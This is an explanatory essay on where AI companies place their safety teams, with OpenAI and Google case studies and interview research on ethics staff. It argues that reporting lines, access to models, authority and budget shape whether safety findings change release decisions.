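# What happens to AI safety work when companies class it as ethics or reputation management

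## Where safety work can sit in a company

Safety work at AI companies means finding, measuring and reducing the harms that their systems could cause, from producing biased outputs in a hiring tool to helping someone build weapons. The people who do it have words like "safety", "responsible AI", "ethics" or "preparedness" in their job titles. Some sit with the researchers who train the models, while others belong to a product group, the legal office, an ethics office or the public-policy department. Many people suspect that when a company treats safety as a branch of ethics or reputation management, its managers will heed the work less, cut it sooner, and steer it towards whatever might look bad in the press.

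Testing that suspicion requires a few corporate terms. A team's *reporting line* is the chain of managers from the team to the chief executive or the board. Its *budget category* is the heading under which the company plans and cuts its spending, such as research, product, compliance or corporate overhead. A *cost centre* is a unit that spends money and gets no credit for revenue. Most safety teams are cost centres, but so are the legal department and much basic research, so the label alone predicts little. At an AI company the budget also includes time on the processors that run the models, and a safety team without it cannot run many tests, even if its salaries are good.

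*Sign-off authority* is a formal right to block or delay a release until someone meets certain conditions. OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025) records a public discussion that October in which Joshua Achiam, an executive, explained that the board's safety and security committee has final authority over releases and safety standards, and that its directors may consider only the company's mission when they decide. Under such an arrangement, a tester can supply evidence for a delay but cannot order one. Some practitioners want people at lower levels to have this right too. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry, and took their early findings to a workshop at a machine-learning conference. One recommendation from the workshop was to create veto ability across levels of the organisation. This is good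 evidence of what people close to the work thought they lacked, but it doesn't show what a veto achieves.

Companies also choose between a *central team*, which serves the whole company from outside the product and research groups, and an *embedded team*, whose members belong to the group whose work they assess. Embedded staff hear about a new model early and know which engineer to ask, but their manager is often the person who wants the model released. Central staff can be blunter, but they tend to get involved late. Companies faced the same choice over privacy. Rakova and colleagues cite research in which Bamberger and Mulligan recommended combining a dedicated privacy professional who works across departments with more expertise inside the business units and a regular place on the board's agenda.

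### One test, five departments

A company about to release a language model may want to know whether the model would help somebody make a biological weapon. Testers write questions about the steps such a person would have to take, try to get past the model's refusals, and compare the answers with what a textbook or a search engine already offers. A more expensive version recruits novices, gives half of them the model, and checks whether that half gets further on a harmless stand-in task. The testers then report to someone who can release the model, release it with filters, or hold it back. The process requires judgement throughout, including about how hard to push against the refusals, how much extra help is too much, and when to stop looking.

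If the testers work in **research**, the head of research sets their goals, and the first people to hear the result are those who trained the model and can retrain it. Their managers value a sound method and a finding that improves the next training run. The testers also have the large advantage of getting unfinished models early. But the same head of research is responsible for making the models more capable, and the biology test competes with those experiments for processors. Achiam said in October 2025 that OpenAI's safety teams, like its other researchers, wished they could run more experiments. Achiam also described a split within OpenAI's research staff between people who work mainly on releases and people whom the company shields from such demands, sometimes for a year or two. A biology tester could be in either group, and the job would be quite different in each. *OpenAI folds safety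 into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved further towards the research placement in July 2026 by merging safety and research under a new vice-president.

In a **product** group, safety work is planned around a launch date. A product manager sets the goals, the results go to the launch meeting, and success means a product that ships on time, causes few incidents and does not annoy its users. The testing is quick and practical. If the model gives a dangerous answer to a question in Portuguese, an engineer can have a filter in place within days. But product managers learn mostly from what customers do, and almost no customer will attempt a biological attack, while biology students blocked by the new filter will complain at once. The company therefore hears when a filter is too strict, but rarely learns that one is too lax until it leads to serious harm.

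**Legal and compliance** staff take their goals from a statute, a contract or a public commitment that somebody could enforce. The general counsel hears test results first and may restrict who else sees them. The staff succeed if their records show a regulator or a court that the company ran the tests it had promised. Such an obligation makes the tests hard to skip, even when money is short. But it gives nobody a reason to go beyond the requirement, which lawmakers may have written with older models in mind. Rakova and colleagues note that researchers who study legal compliance still disagree about whether compliance processes lead to more ethical behaviour at all.

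An **ethics** office usually has the most freedom but the fewest formal procedures. Its head sets goals from the company's published principles and may ask questions that no product manager would, such as whether the company should build the model at all. The office then advises research or product leaders. Success is hard to define, so managers may end up counting reviews and training sessions. The biology test fits poorly here because it needs specialists and access to a model without its safeguards, and an advisory office has to request both. In interviews with people in various posts, Rakova and colleagues most often heard about a lack of accountability, poorly informed trade-offs against performance, misaligned incentives, and decision-makers who reacted only to outside pressure. An office that can only advise has little power to change any of these.

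**Public policy** is a *reputation function*, a department whose managers, like communications staff, answer for how outsiders see the company. Google, which calls its version global affairs, has had safety teams both there and in research. The head of policy sets goals partly in response to what legislators and officials are asking, and these people are also much of the audience for the results. The department succeeds if they trust the company, or at least if no hostile law passes. The biology test could do rather well here, because governments care about weapons and a policy chief often has better access to the chief executive than a laboratory manager does. A bad result creates a conflict, because the same department has to report it and limit the damage. The department may also see the model only after the researchers have finished with it.

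These are rough descriptions of incentives, and a stubborn head of testing with allies on the board could run a good programme from any of the five positions. Companies also mix the categories. At the time of the October 2025 event, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, oversaw policy, legal and social impact research.

### A team's name is not its job

People who argue about where safety work sits often fail to distinguish a team's name, its mandate (the tasks its managers gave it), its reporting line and its budget. Outsiders nearly always know the name, but they have to infer the mandate from job adverts and interviews, and they seldom learn the reporting line or the budget.

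OpenAI's mission alignment team shows how misleading a team's name can be. In AI research, "alignment" normally means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The "mission" in this team's name was OpenAI's own mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on 25 September 2024 that Achiam would lead the team. In early 2026 OpenAI closed it, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the news, reported that OpenAI had created the team to promote its stated mission.

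Other outlets gave different accounts. Panda (2026) wrote in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'* that OpenAI had formed the team to keep its models safe and aligned with human values, and counted the closure as the second time the company had disbanded "a core safety-focused unit". Data Phoenix, an AI news site, quoted OpenAI calling the team "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the mission and the impact of AI, but also said the team played some part in safe development by keeping the company's internal operations consistent with the mission.

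Most of the evidence about the mandate supports Platformer's account. OpenAI's biography of Achiam for an event in October 2025 gave his job as "defining and evangelizing the mission". The event's host, who worked in OpenAI's global affairs team, praised Achiam's team for its work with philanthropists, a gathering of university faculty, and much of the company's engagement with outside experts. Those experts had evaluated OpenAI's models, among other things, which is the closest the host's description came to safety work. Achiam spoke of "the safety teams" as colleagues who brought their wishes to him. In its job advert for a *Government Partnerships Communications Lead*, OpenAI describes its communications staff as people who "explain our technology, values, and approach to safely building powerful AI". This is very similar to how it described the mission alignment team.

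Promoting a company's mission is not safety work either. Fortune (2026) reported that the mission statement in OpenAI's latest tax filing no longer had the word "safely", which every earlier filing had included. An employee could spend all year explaining the new wording to the public without testing any models.

By contrast, 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai about Achiam's decision to leave OpenAI in July, stated that the February change had removed Achiam's power to review new products before launch. If so, the team had real influence over release decisions. However, OpenAI's descriptions of the job don't mention this power, and Achiam had attributed final authority to the board committee. Perhaps Achiam could comment on a launch but not stop it, which would fit both accounts. Without a second source, the claim is too weak to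 support a conclusion.

The mission alignment team probably doesn't belong on a list of safety teams that OpenAI has closed, or belongs there only with a note. According to the company, its members went on to similar work elsewhere, so even the loss of the work is uncertain. But counting only technical teams inside research as safety teams would exclude the cases that the suspicion is about, and would guarantee the finding that reputation departments never lose a safety team. The fair test is whether the team's job was to find, measure or reduce harm from the models. Even a team that clearly had that job can be hard to count. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

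### Three claims to test

The suspicion contains three claims, any of which could be true without the others. For example, a team with no power might last for years because it costs little and makes the company look good, which is the main charge in accusations of ethics washing. A team might also have real influence but make enemies by using it and be disbanded within eighteen months.

The first claim is that a safety team loses influence when its company classes its work as ethics or reputation management. Good evidence would be whether release decisions changed after the team reported problems, ideally compared for the same team before and after it moved department. Early access to models and a share of computing time are also useful signs. Counting vetoes is not enough, because developers who expect a tough review fix problems beforehand, so a very influential team may rarely need to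 block anything.

**Survival** is easier to observe, since closures make the news. But companies close teams of every kind, so a list of closed ethics teams cannot show whether teams under an ethics or reputation heading lose more staff and close sooner than others. A better test compares them with teams of similar size and age at the same company in the same round of cuts. It also helps to track the staff and their tasks, since a company can continue a team's work after closing it, or quietly drop the work while keeping the team's name.

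The third claim is that classing safety work as ethics or reputation management shifts its **priorities** towards visible embarrassments, such as an offensive answer that anyone can screenshot, and away from harms that outsiders cannot easily see. A company's time sheets or testing plans would settle this, if anyone could get them. Without them, researchers can check whether a team's projects follow the news. But some embarrassing failures are also dangerous, and a team is right to deal with those first, so the evidence has to show less serious problems displacing more serious ones.

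For all three claims, other causes can produce the same pattern. Small teams are easier to close than large ones wherever they sit, and the mission alignment team had seven people. A new chief executive may cut half the company, including the ethics staff. Competitive pressure shortens testing in every department, so a team that loses influence during a race with a rival may have lost it because of deadlines. A manager's own standing can also affect a team's influence. Achiam had been at OpenAI since 2017 and had a background in safety research, and people like that can be listened to more than their place in the organisation chart would suggest. When such a person leaves, the team may fade even though its reporting line hasn't changed.

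A safety team's loss of support may also be the reason for its move, rather than a result of it. Executives who have already lost interest in a team may move it to the policy department as a first step towards closing it, and the new department then gets the blame for a decision made before the move. The order of events gives some evidence. The placement is a more plausible cause if the team kept its staff, computing time and access to models until the transfer and lost them afterwards than if the cuts came first.

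## Reporting lines: Google's safety teams in research and in policy

Google is a useful case for studying how a safety team's position within a company affects its work, because it has had safety teams in both its research division and its policy department, and has moved several of them. All of these teams worked under the same chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which avoids some of the difficulties of comparing different companies. But the teams did different work, and Google often moved them during a larger reorganisation.

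### How a manager can change what a finding does

Suppose a tester finds that an unfinished model gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus. Whether anyone acts on this depends partly on whom the tester works for.

Testers need to see a model early enough for developers to fix the problems they find. Developers save intermediate versions throughout training and decide who may query them. After an early warning, they can still remove virology papers from the training data or train the model to refuse dangerous requests. A week before launch, they can do little except add a filter or postpone the release. Testers in the same division as the developers get early versions, and they also see the planning documents and chat channels that cover what the next model should be able to do. Testers in another division rely on an agreement, which busy developers may interpret narrowly. Developers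 can also exclude testers by accident, for example by forgetting to invite them to a meeting.

The tester then reports the finding to a manager, who passes it up until it reaches somebody who can hold the release. Anyone along the way can soften the report or decide that it can wait. If the developers disagree with the tester, the dispute goes to the first manager they share. If the testers work in the research lab, that may be the head of the lab, who understands the model and could settle the dispute quickly, but who is also under pressure to release the model. If the testers belong to the policy department, the first shared manager may be the chief executive, and few people will take a moderate problem that far.

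It also matters who can overrule the tester. Koray Kavukcuoglu became head of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, in August 2026. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on the lab's major decisions, as Cai reported in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*. Kavukcuoglu can therefore overrule a tester who works in the lab, and also has power over that tester's budget and career. A tester in another division is better protected, because Kavukcuoglu could still ignore the advice but would find it harder to punish the person who gave it.

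When managers won't listen, researchers sometimes try to persuade people outside the company, which usually requires permission to publish. Research managers tend to want papers because they attract good scientists, although Google added a separate review for sensitive topics in 2020. Policy managers have more reason to consider how a hostile legislator might use a paper.

Managers also rate people's work, recommend their raises and approve or refuse their transfers. They rarely need to threaten anyone, because staff can see which colleagues get promoted and for what. A right to transfer protects the work as well as the staff, because members of a team whose new department turns out badly can take their skills to another team in the company instead of resigning.

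Even a researcher in the favoured division can run out of people to appeal to. Alex Turner, who spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, tried to stop Google from letting the Pentagon use Gemini, its main family of models, on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes Turner's lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, his decision to message the CEO directly when nobody else was responding, and a proposed framework that went unevaluated. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google signed the deal in April 2026 and Turner resigned in June. The dispute concerned a defence contract rather than a test result, and safety researchers probably had no formal part in approving it. But Turner had access to the most senior scientists, which is what people usually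 want from a research placement, and it made no difference to the decision.

### The Ethical AI group in Google Research

Google Research, the company's general research division, had an Ethical AI group that Margaret Mitchell founded and, from 2018, led with Timnit Gebru. The group studied topics such as bias in machine learning. Its members were scientists in the same division as people who were building language models, and they published in the same journals and conferences. Being in the research division was not enough to protect the group's critical work.

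In the autumn of 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and several co-authors wrote a paper about the risks of large language models, including the energy needed to train them and the biases they pick up from their training text. It later appeared as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. In November Megan Kacholia, a vice-president two levels above Gebru, told her to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and exactly what they had said, and wrote that she would work out a leaving date if Google would not meet her conditions. She also sent an email to an internal mailing list criticising how the company treated women and minority staff. On 2 December Google told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says that she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

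Dean, then head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email to staff. He wrote that the paper had gone to internal review a day before an external deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and that it left out relevant research on making models more efficient and less biased. He also wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying, and that the company had declined them and respected her decision to leave. Colleagues replied that reviewers routinely approved papers at the last minute. Both sides could be right about the facts, because a company can have a two-week rule that it seldom enforces and then enforce it against a paper its managers dislike.

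Several of the mechanisms above combined here. The managers who controlled publication also controlled Gebru's job, and they were responsible for research on the kind of model that the paper criticised. Her direct manager, Samy Bengio, publicly supported her, but his superiors made the decision. The rest of the group seems to have seen the dispute as being about the reporting line. They wrote to Pichai that month with requests that included removing Kacholia from their management chain.

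Google locked Mitchell out of its systems in January 2021 and fired her in February. The company said it had found several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. According to news reports, Mitchell had used a script to search her own messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. Google's stated grounds could have led to dismissal in any department, so Mitchell's firing is weaker evidence than Gebru's about the effects of a team's placement within the company.

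In the same week Google put Marian Croak, an engineering vice-president, in charge of a new centre that joined the responsible-AI teams in Google Research, including the Ethical AI group. The group no longer reported to the vice-president it had objected to, but Croak reported to Dean, so it stayed in the same division under the same head. Bengio resigned in April. In May Croak said that Google planned to double its AI ethics research staff to about 200. Within six months the group had lost both of its leaders in a dispute over what it could publish, while a count of employees would have shown AI ethics at Google growing.

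### The Responsible Innovation team in global affairs

Google's Responsible Innovation team, known internally as RESIN, did more routine work. Other employees brought it projects to check against the AI Principles, which Google had adopted in 2018 after staff protested against Project Maven, a defence contract. In 2022 Google moved the team into the compliance unit of global affairs, its policy department. The company described this as ensuring "more centralized governance across all Google product areas". Wired reported in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* that some members feared the move would bias their work.

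The team of about 30 people carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023. That is about ten a week, or one every three weeks for each member, so many of the reviews must have been fairly brief. In an afternoon, a competent reviewer can spot that a voice-cloning tool would be useful to fraudsters, but could not run the biology test described earlier. The number of reviews does show that the team still had work to do once it was in the policy department.

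The group also had some power. According to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, it stopped the release of AI image generators and of voice synthesis algorithms that people could have used to make deepfakes. Some of these decisions may predate the 2022 move, and any that do are not evidence for placing the group in policy. But they show that a small review team outside the research labs could keep finished technology off the market.

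Every Google project had to undergo a privacy review, but for most teams a review against the AI Principles was optional. Product managers who expected an awkward answer could often avoid asking. Jen Gennai, who led RESIN, told a Google conference in 2022 that responsible AI improved products, and argued more generally that early reviews prevent expensive mistakes. These arguments are sensible, and they are also the kind a manager has to make when other departments can skip her team's reviews. Making the reviews mandatory might have changed the team's influence more than moving it to another department.

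Google broke up the team in January 2024. Four people familiar with the changes said that it had lost its leader and was being restructured, according to the opening of the Wired article, which OODA Loop carried. A spokesperson said that the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details. That month, Pichai had put responsible AI at the top of the company's priorities for the year.

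RESIN therefore did a good deal of work in global affairs, and it stayed in the compliance unit for two years at most. The responsible-AI teams in Google Research stayed in their division longer, although under new managers and without the founders of the best-known group. Neither record shows whether the work was good. Only the reviews themselves would show whether the move biased them, as RESIN's members had feared, and the total of 500 doesn't show how many reviews led to a product change.

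### Moving closer to the models

Google's responsible-AI researchers and its main model developers worked for a while in different divisions. In April 2023 the company merged Google Brain, which had been part of Google Research, with DeepMind, the London lab it had bought in 2014. The new unit, Google DeepMind, took over development of the largest models. Fortune (2023) reported that Google Research would continue to work on responsible AI, among other subjects, under James Manyika, the senior vice-president for technology and society.

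A year later, in April 2024, Google changed its mind and announced in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible-AI teams in Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". It had recently moved other responsibility teams, which may have included some of RESIN's staff, into its central trust and safety department, where it said it was investing more in testing. Google promised that the changes would make responsibility and accountability clearer.

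This announcement is the nearest thing to an official Google position on reporting lines. In it, Google says that safety teams do better work at crucial points in development when they are close to the people who train the models. Google published no measurements to support this, and companies sometimes give reasons for reorganisations that they wanted anyway. But Google had tried both arrangements, and it chose this one when it could have left the teams where they were.

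### The 2026 transfer

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, would stop running the lab and become its chair. Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice-president and now reports to Pichai. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) wrote at length about Gemini, science and the approach of AGI, but did not mention the lab's responsibility team. Cai reported that at a staff meeting the next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said several "nontechnical" teams would move from the lab into Google's corporate reporting structure.

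Later that month Erin Woo reported in the Wall Street Journal that DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, would move to global affairs in early September. Woo had seen an internal email announcing the change and some of the discussion on staff message boards. Quartz also covered the move. Drecksler (2026) writes in *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* that the team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on their users. "Nontechnical" would be an odd description of the weapons-risk testing, but Cai did not list the teams that the executives had in mind, and Google may have announced the two changes separately.

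Members of the team told their managers that the transfer would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini developers were doing. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, an account of the Journal's story by the whistleblower support group Blueprint for Free Speech, explains that people who see less of the developers' work may no longer know which research questions to ask. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that staff feared they would become worse at spotting cybersecurity threats in new models. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused.

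Google replied that many of its teams work on safety, and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would make them better able to inform the safety of its models and products. Helen King, the senior executive in charge of DeepMind's responsibility work, gave the staff assurances about their access, computing and staffing.

Google's reason for the 2026 move is reasonable. If one group tests for weapons risks while another writes the rules for customers, they may duplicate work or miss problems that neither group covers, and a single department can give governments a consistent answer. But in 2024 Google moved responsibility teams to be near the model developers, and in 2026 it moved one away to be near other responsibility teams. It may be unclear how many people moved both times, but the reasons for the two moves conflict. Google has not said publicly why being near the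 developers mattered less in 2026 than in 2024.

King's assurances were presumably meant to deal with that drawback, and they cover the resources that are easiest to promise. The most concrete is computing, which is scarce at Google. Cai described tension between the cloud division and DeepMind over the company's limited supply of AI chips. A team in global affairs would be asking for processors from a lab that has too few for its own experiments. Access is harder to define, because testers could be promised that they may query a model without knowing when they will get it or whether they will see a version without safeguards. Nobody can guarantee informal conversations, such as one in the canteen where a tester learns that the next model will be much better at chemistry.

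The objection about independence is less straightforward. Formally, the team became more independent of the people whose work it assesses, since its managers no longer answer to the head of DeepMind. This might matter a good deal in 2026. The lab was behind its rivals, and its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed three release deadlines, according to Nolan. A head of research in that position has strong reasons to want short tests with reassuring results. But the team's new managers lobby for the company. If a study found that a chatbot leaves some lonely users worse off, the results might arrive while the policy department was arguing against a law on that subject. The staff's fear makes sense if they think a lobbyist's pressure is harder to resist than an engineer's, and it may be, because an engineer can at least check the finding.

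The refused transfers matter more than the fears because they had already happened. The refusals removed a safeguard just when people wanted to use it. A manager could argue that if everyone who disliked the move had been allowed to opt out, global affairs might have received a team without its best specialists. But those who were refused could only accept the new department or leave the company, and AI researchers with experience of weapons testing can presumably find other jobs.

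### Who stayed, and what has happened since

Some safety researchers remained in DeepMind. Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns* lists teams there that cover model behaviour, privacy and security, and states that the transferred team would keep its access to DeepMind's computing. The article is an anonymous summary without references, so its list needs some caution. The evidence for another team, AGI safety, is firmer. Mathrubhumi's *'ഭീഷണി വളരെ വലുത്'* (2026), a Malayalam news story from mid-September, identifies Josh Engels, who had just resigned, as a researcher on that team.

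If these reports are right, Google split its safety work between two departments. People who study how a model behaves, or how to keep a very capable one under control, stayed with the researchers, while those who study what users might do with a model and how it might affect them went to the department that handles policy and deals with governments. Testing for weapons risks could have gone to either, because it is among the more technical kinds of safety work but its results interest officials more than almost anything else a lab produces. It went to the policy department, and Google seems to have given more weight to officials' interest in the results than to the technical nature of the work.

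Engels left at about the same time as another DeepMind researcher, Bilal Chughtai. Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, reported that Chughtai thought AI might be advancing faster than research on aligning it, and that Engels expected advanced systems to be able to cause serious harm within five years. Both men resigned within weeks of the transfer, but they gave the dangers of AI as their reason, and Engels belonged to a team that apparently stayed where it was. Safety teams placed in research also lose people, as when Turner resigned from DeepMind's safety staff before Google announced the move.

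As of early December 2026, there seem to have been no further news reports about the transferred team. Nobody has reported that it lost access to models, that managers suppressed a finding, or that its members left in large numbers, but nobody has reported that the new arrangement works well either. Three months is a short time, and most people who could describe the effects still work for Google. The staff's prediction of harm therefore remains unconfirmed. They know the work better than any outsider, but they were also being moved against their will, which tends to make people pessimistic.

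RESIN is the closest precedent for the forecast. Its members had similar fears in 2022, and a year later the team was completing ten reviews a week, so a sudden collapse of the transferred team's work seems unlikely. The precedent is less reassuring about the team's influence. RESIN can judge many projects from a description and a demonstration, but DeepMind's weapons testers need the model itself, preferably weeks before release, and depend much more on the goodwill of the people training it.

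Gebru's research group had the access that the 2026 team feared losing, but Google dismissed her when a vice-president in her own division objected to a paper. Google's record fits the view that working in research helps people find problems but gives them little protection when their findings annoy the managers above them. It offers much less support for the simpler view that research keeps safety teams strong and policy makes them weak.

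Gemini 4 could provide a better test, since Google was developing it when the team changed departments. Google's records would show how many weeks the testers had with each version of it and of earlier Gemini models, and whether the developers changed anything as a result. A clear drop in access would point to the transfer, because King's assurances imply that the team still had its access and computing when it left. But the lab had also got a new head weeks before the transfer and was hurrying to catch up with its rivals, and either could have cut the time for testing even without the transfer.

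## Influence without authority: what ethics staff report

Most product teams at Google could skip a review against the company's AI Principles. Ethics staff at other companies have described a similar weakness to researchers. They say their employers want them to find problems but give them no power to require fixes, so they have to rely on persuasion.

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) describe in detail how this works. They interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting companies with about 6,000 employees or more. Some belonged to responsible-AI teams and others to trust and safety, the department that deals with abuse and harmful content. Four worked in machine learning outside ethics, so the study includes a little evidence from the people ethics staff have to convince.

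The interviewees found most engineers and product managers agreeable, though some became defensive in response to specific criticism. But senior managers had given the ethics staff little authority and few resources, so each improvement depended on somebody's goodwill. Ali and colleagues call these employees "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to build support for every change themselves, and see this as decoupling, a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and what it does.

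### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Product managers decide how a project spends its time and money, and their careers depend partly on launching on schedule. A fairness test takes staff time, and repairing a biased dataset may mean paying people to label it again. Ethics staff without a budget sometimes had to ask the product manager for this time and money. They also tended to see products late, often after engineers had trained the model. Gabriel (the names in the study are pseudonyms) thought earlier reviews would prevent most of the anger about delays, and wondered why teams waited so long. Probably nobody required them to come sooner, and a review looks like extra work to a team with a tight schedule.

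Companies also direct their teams using a few metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, which seldom reflect ethics work. James interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by restraining it, and he never saw strong enough evidence. Without that proof, the company kept favouring whatever increased engagement, though it apparently asked for much less proof that the product was harmless.

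When ethics staff recommended tools that measure how well a model works for different groups of people, even willing engineers asked whether 80% or 85% would count as a pass, and often there was no clear answer. In *Ethics Owners*, Moss and Metcalf trace the difficulties of ethics staff to a mismatch between an industry that is good at scalable solutions and harms that depend on highly specific contexts. For example, a gap in accuracy that hardly matters in a music recommender could be very serious in a tool for diagnosing skin cancer.

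Frequent reorganisations made all this harder. James had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what his team had already tried. Reorganisations do more damage to advisory teams than to teams with formal powers, such as a rule that every launch needs their signature, which can survive a change of managers. Advisory teams rely on personal relationships, and a friendship with the lead engineer is of little use once that engineer has moved to another product.

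### How staff persuade, and how often they fail

Dave, who worked in trust and safety, would ask around to find out whose opinion counted on a product team and make sure that person was in the room when he presented his results. Kate rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers, and told them she was there to help them make a better product. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed in late 2019 relied on fear of the press instead. They asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem, and one circulated screenshots of a system's worst outputs.

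Kate's approach works well when a fault also annoys customers. It is much less useful when the harm falls on people who never use the product, or when the company shouldn't build it at all. Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had seen cases where the right answer was to leave AI out of a feature, which is hard to present as an improvement to the AI.

Relying on persuasion also directs scrutiny to the wrong places. Ethics staff put their effort into teams that welcomed them, and sometimes gave up on teams that didn't. Siva, a director at a large technology company, said that ethical problems rarely came up there and had never consulted its fairness team, although academics had criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of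 them had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) reports a survey on AI auditing with 152 responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit. Of these 56 auditors, 80% had recommended at least one change that nobody made. Ali and colleagues cite this figure as evidence of weak support for audits, but it doesn't show what share of recommendations companies ignored. An auditor who saw 49 out of 50 recommendations carried out would still count towards the 80%.

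In the survey, 28 of 43 auditors said their unmet needs included a commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time, and 23 said they lacked the power to require specific changes before release. None of the in-house auditors lacked access to the data or technical details they needed, compared with about half of the outside auditors, who included contractors and independent researchers. Only 12 respondents had worked as in-house auditors, so this is thin evidence, but it fits the pattern at Google, where working near the developers gave the Ethical AI group access without much power.

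### The risk of objecting

Dave had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer and left because, if a serious fault turned up just before a launch, he would be the one to see it and would more or less have to become a whistleblower. He realised that "there were really no protections in place for me". Another interviewee, Sam, said that calling loudly for more caution was risky because the company's process had no place for it.

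When reviews are optional, raising an objection is a personal choice, and colleagues can hold it against the person who raised it. If every product must pass a review, people are more likely to blame the process for a delay. Staff in Dave's position have good reason to report only the faults they can prove. That is dangerous with a new AI model, because the evidence for its most serious risks may still be weak at launch.

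Ali and colleagues found that the pressure was often worse for people from marginalised groups. Ayesha, a Black woman, felt she had to speak up when she thought something terrible was happening, but also had to stay diplomatic with colleagues whose hostility reminded her of white-supremacist threads online. Many interviewees mentioned Gebru's departure from Google as an example of what could happen.

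Many of the people who took these risks had no official role. Of Rakova and colleagues' 26 interviewees, 11 did their responsible-AI work as volunteers on top of another job, and 14 worked on it alone. Some volunteers struggled to explain the work in their performance reviews. The researchers noticed that some people's voices changed when they talked about ethical tensions or accountability. Several interviewees had left their employers by October 2020, although the study does not give their reasons.

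### What staff asked for

Most of the proposals aimed to replace goodwill with rules. Ali and colleagues' interviewees wanted executives to require reviews at the start of a project, fund them, and let ethics staff demand changes before launch. Many also wanted regulation, especially if it carried fines, though some feared that lawmakers would impose the same rules on very different products. A few already worked at companies with a compulsory impact assessment, where a committee had to approve any product the assessment classed as a sensitive use.

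The interviewees didn't expect a checklist to fix anything by itself, but thought it could bring a product to the attention of experts. Metcalf, Moss and boyd are more worried in *Owning Ethics* (2019), for which they interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and offices in California. Most were "ethics owners", whose jobs included responsibility for ethics across the company. *Owning Ethics* argues that checklists suit an industry that already expects social problems to have technical solutions, trusts talented engineers to find them, and lets the market judge the results. It warns that a finished checklist can give the impression that ethics "has been done". Both views are reasonable, and a checklist's value depends largely on whether a worrying answer sends the product to someone who can hold it back.

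When Rakova and colleagues asked which organisational structures helped, interviewees mentioned routes for taking a problem to senior management, processes that held teams to their promises, internal review boards, and jobs that covered several product groups. The obstacles included unclear consequences for ignoring a problem and rewards for technical complexity, whether or not a product needed it. Some companies also lacked the data on sensitive characteristics that staff needed to test for certain kinds of bias. Most interviewees hoped that companies would one day require a review before releasing any new feature.

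The workshop where participants called for a veto attracted people already interested in responsible AI. Several groups there wanted everyone from individual employees to board members to have a veto that no other consideration could override. Taken literally, this would let one mistaken employee permanently end a useful product.

Some organisations have a milder version, an algorithm review board, where a committee checks models or their documentation. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 people in the summer of 2023 for *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024). Most did technical work, and they came from companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight had such a board. Five of those boards, three in health and two in finance, could approve or reject a model. The one board at a technology company could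 only give advice. Seven of the people without a board, including three in technology, thought one would be promising.

The most common advice in that study, from ten of the 17, was to build AI governance into the organisation's existing bodies. A bank's risk department can add AI models to what it already checks, but a technology company may have to create a committee and get people used to following its decisions.

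### A fault two weeks before launch

An invented case, based on obstacles described in these interviews, illustrates what sign-off authority might change. A software company is about to sell a tool that ranks job applicants. Two weeks before launch, an ethics reviewer tests it with pairs of CVs that are identical except that one includes a two-year career break. In a pool of 100 applicants, the break lowers a candidate's rank by 30 places on average. More women than men take such breaks to look after children, so the tool would keep many women from getting an interview.

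Suppose first that the reviewer can only persuade. She tells the product manager about the result, and he agrees that it is bad but suggests fixing it in the first update. A proper repair means relabelling the training examples and retraining the model, which would take five weeks and come out of his budget. The reviewer finds an ally in an engineer who dislikes customers missing good candidates. The engineer hides employment dates from the model, which takes two days and cuts the average drop to 12 places. The product manager accepts this because the launch date doesn't move.

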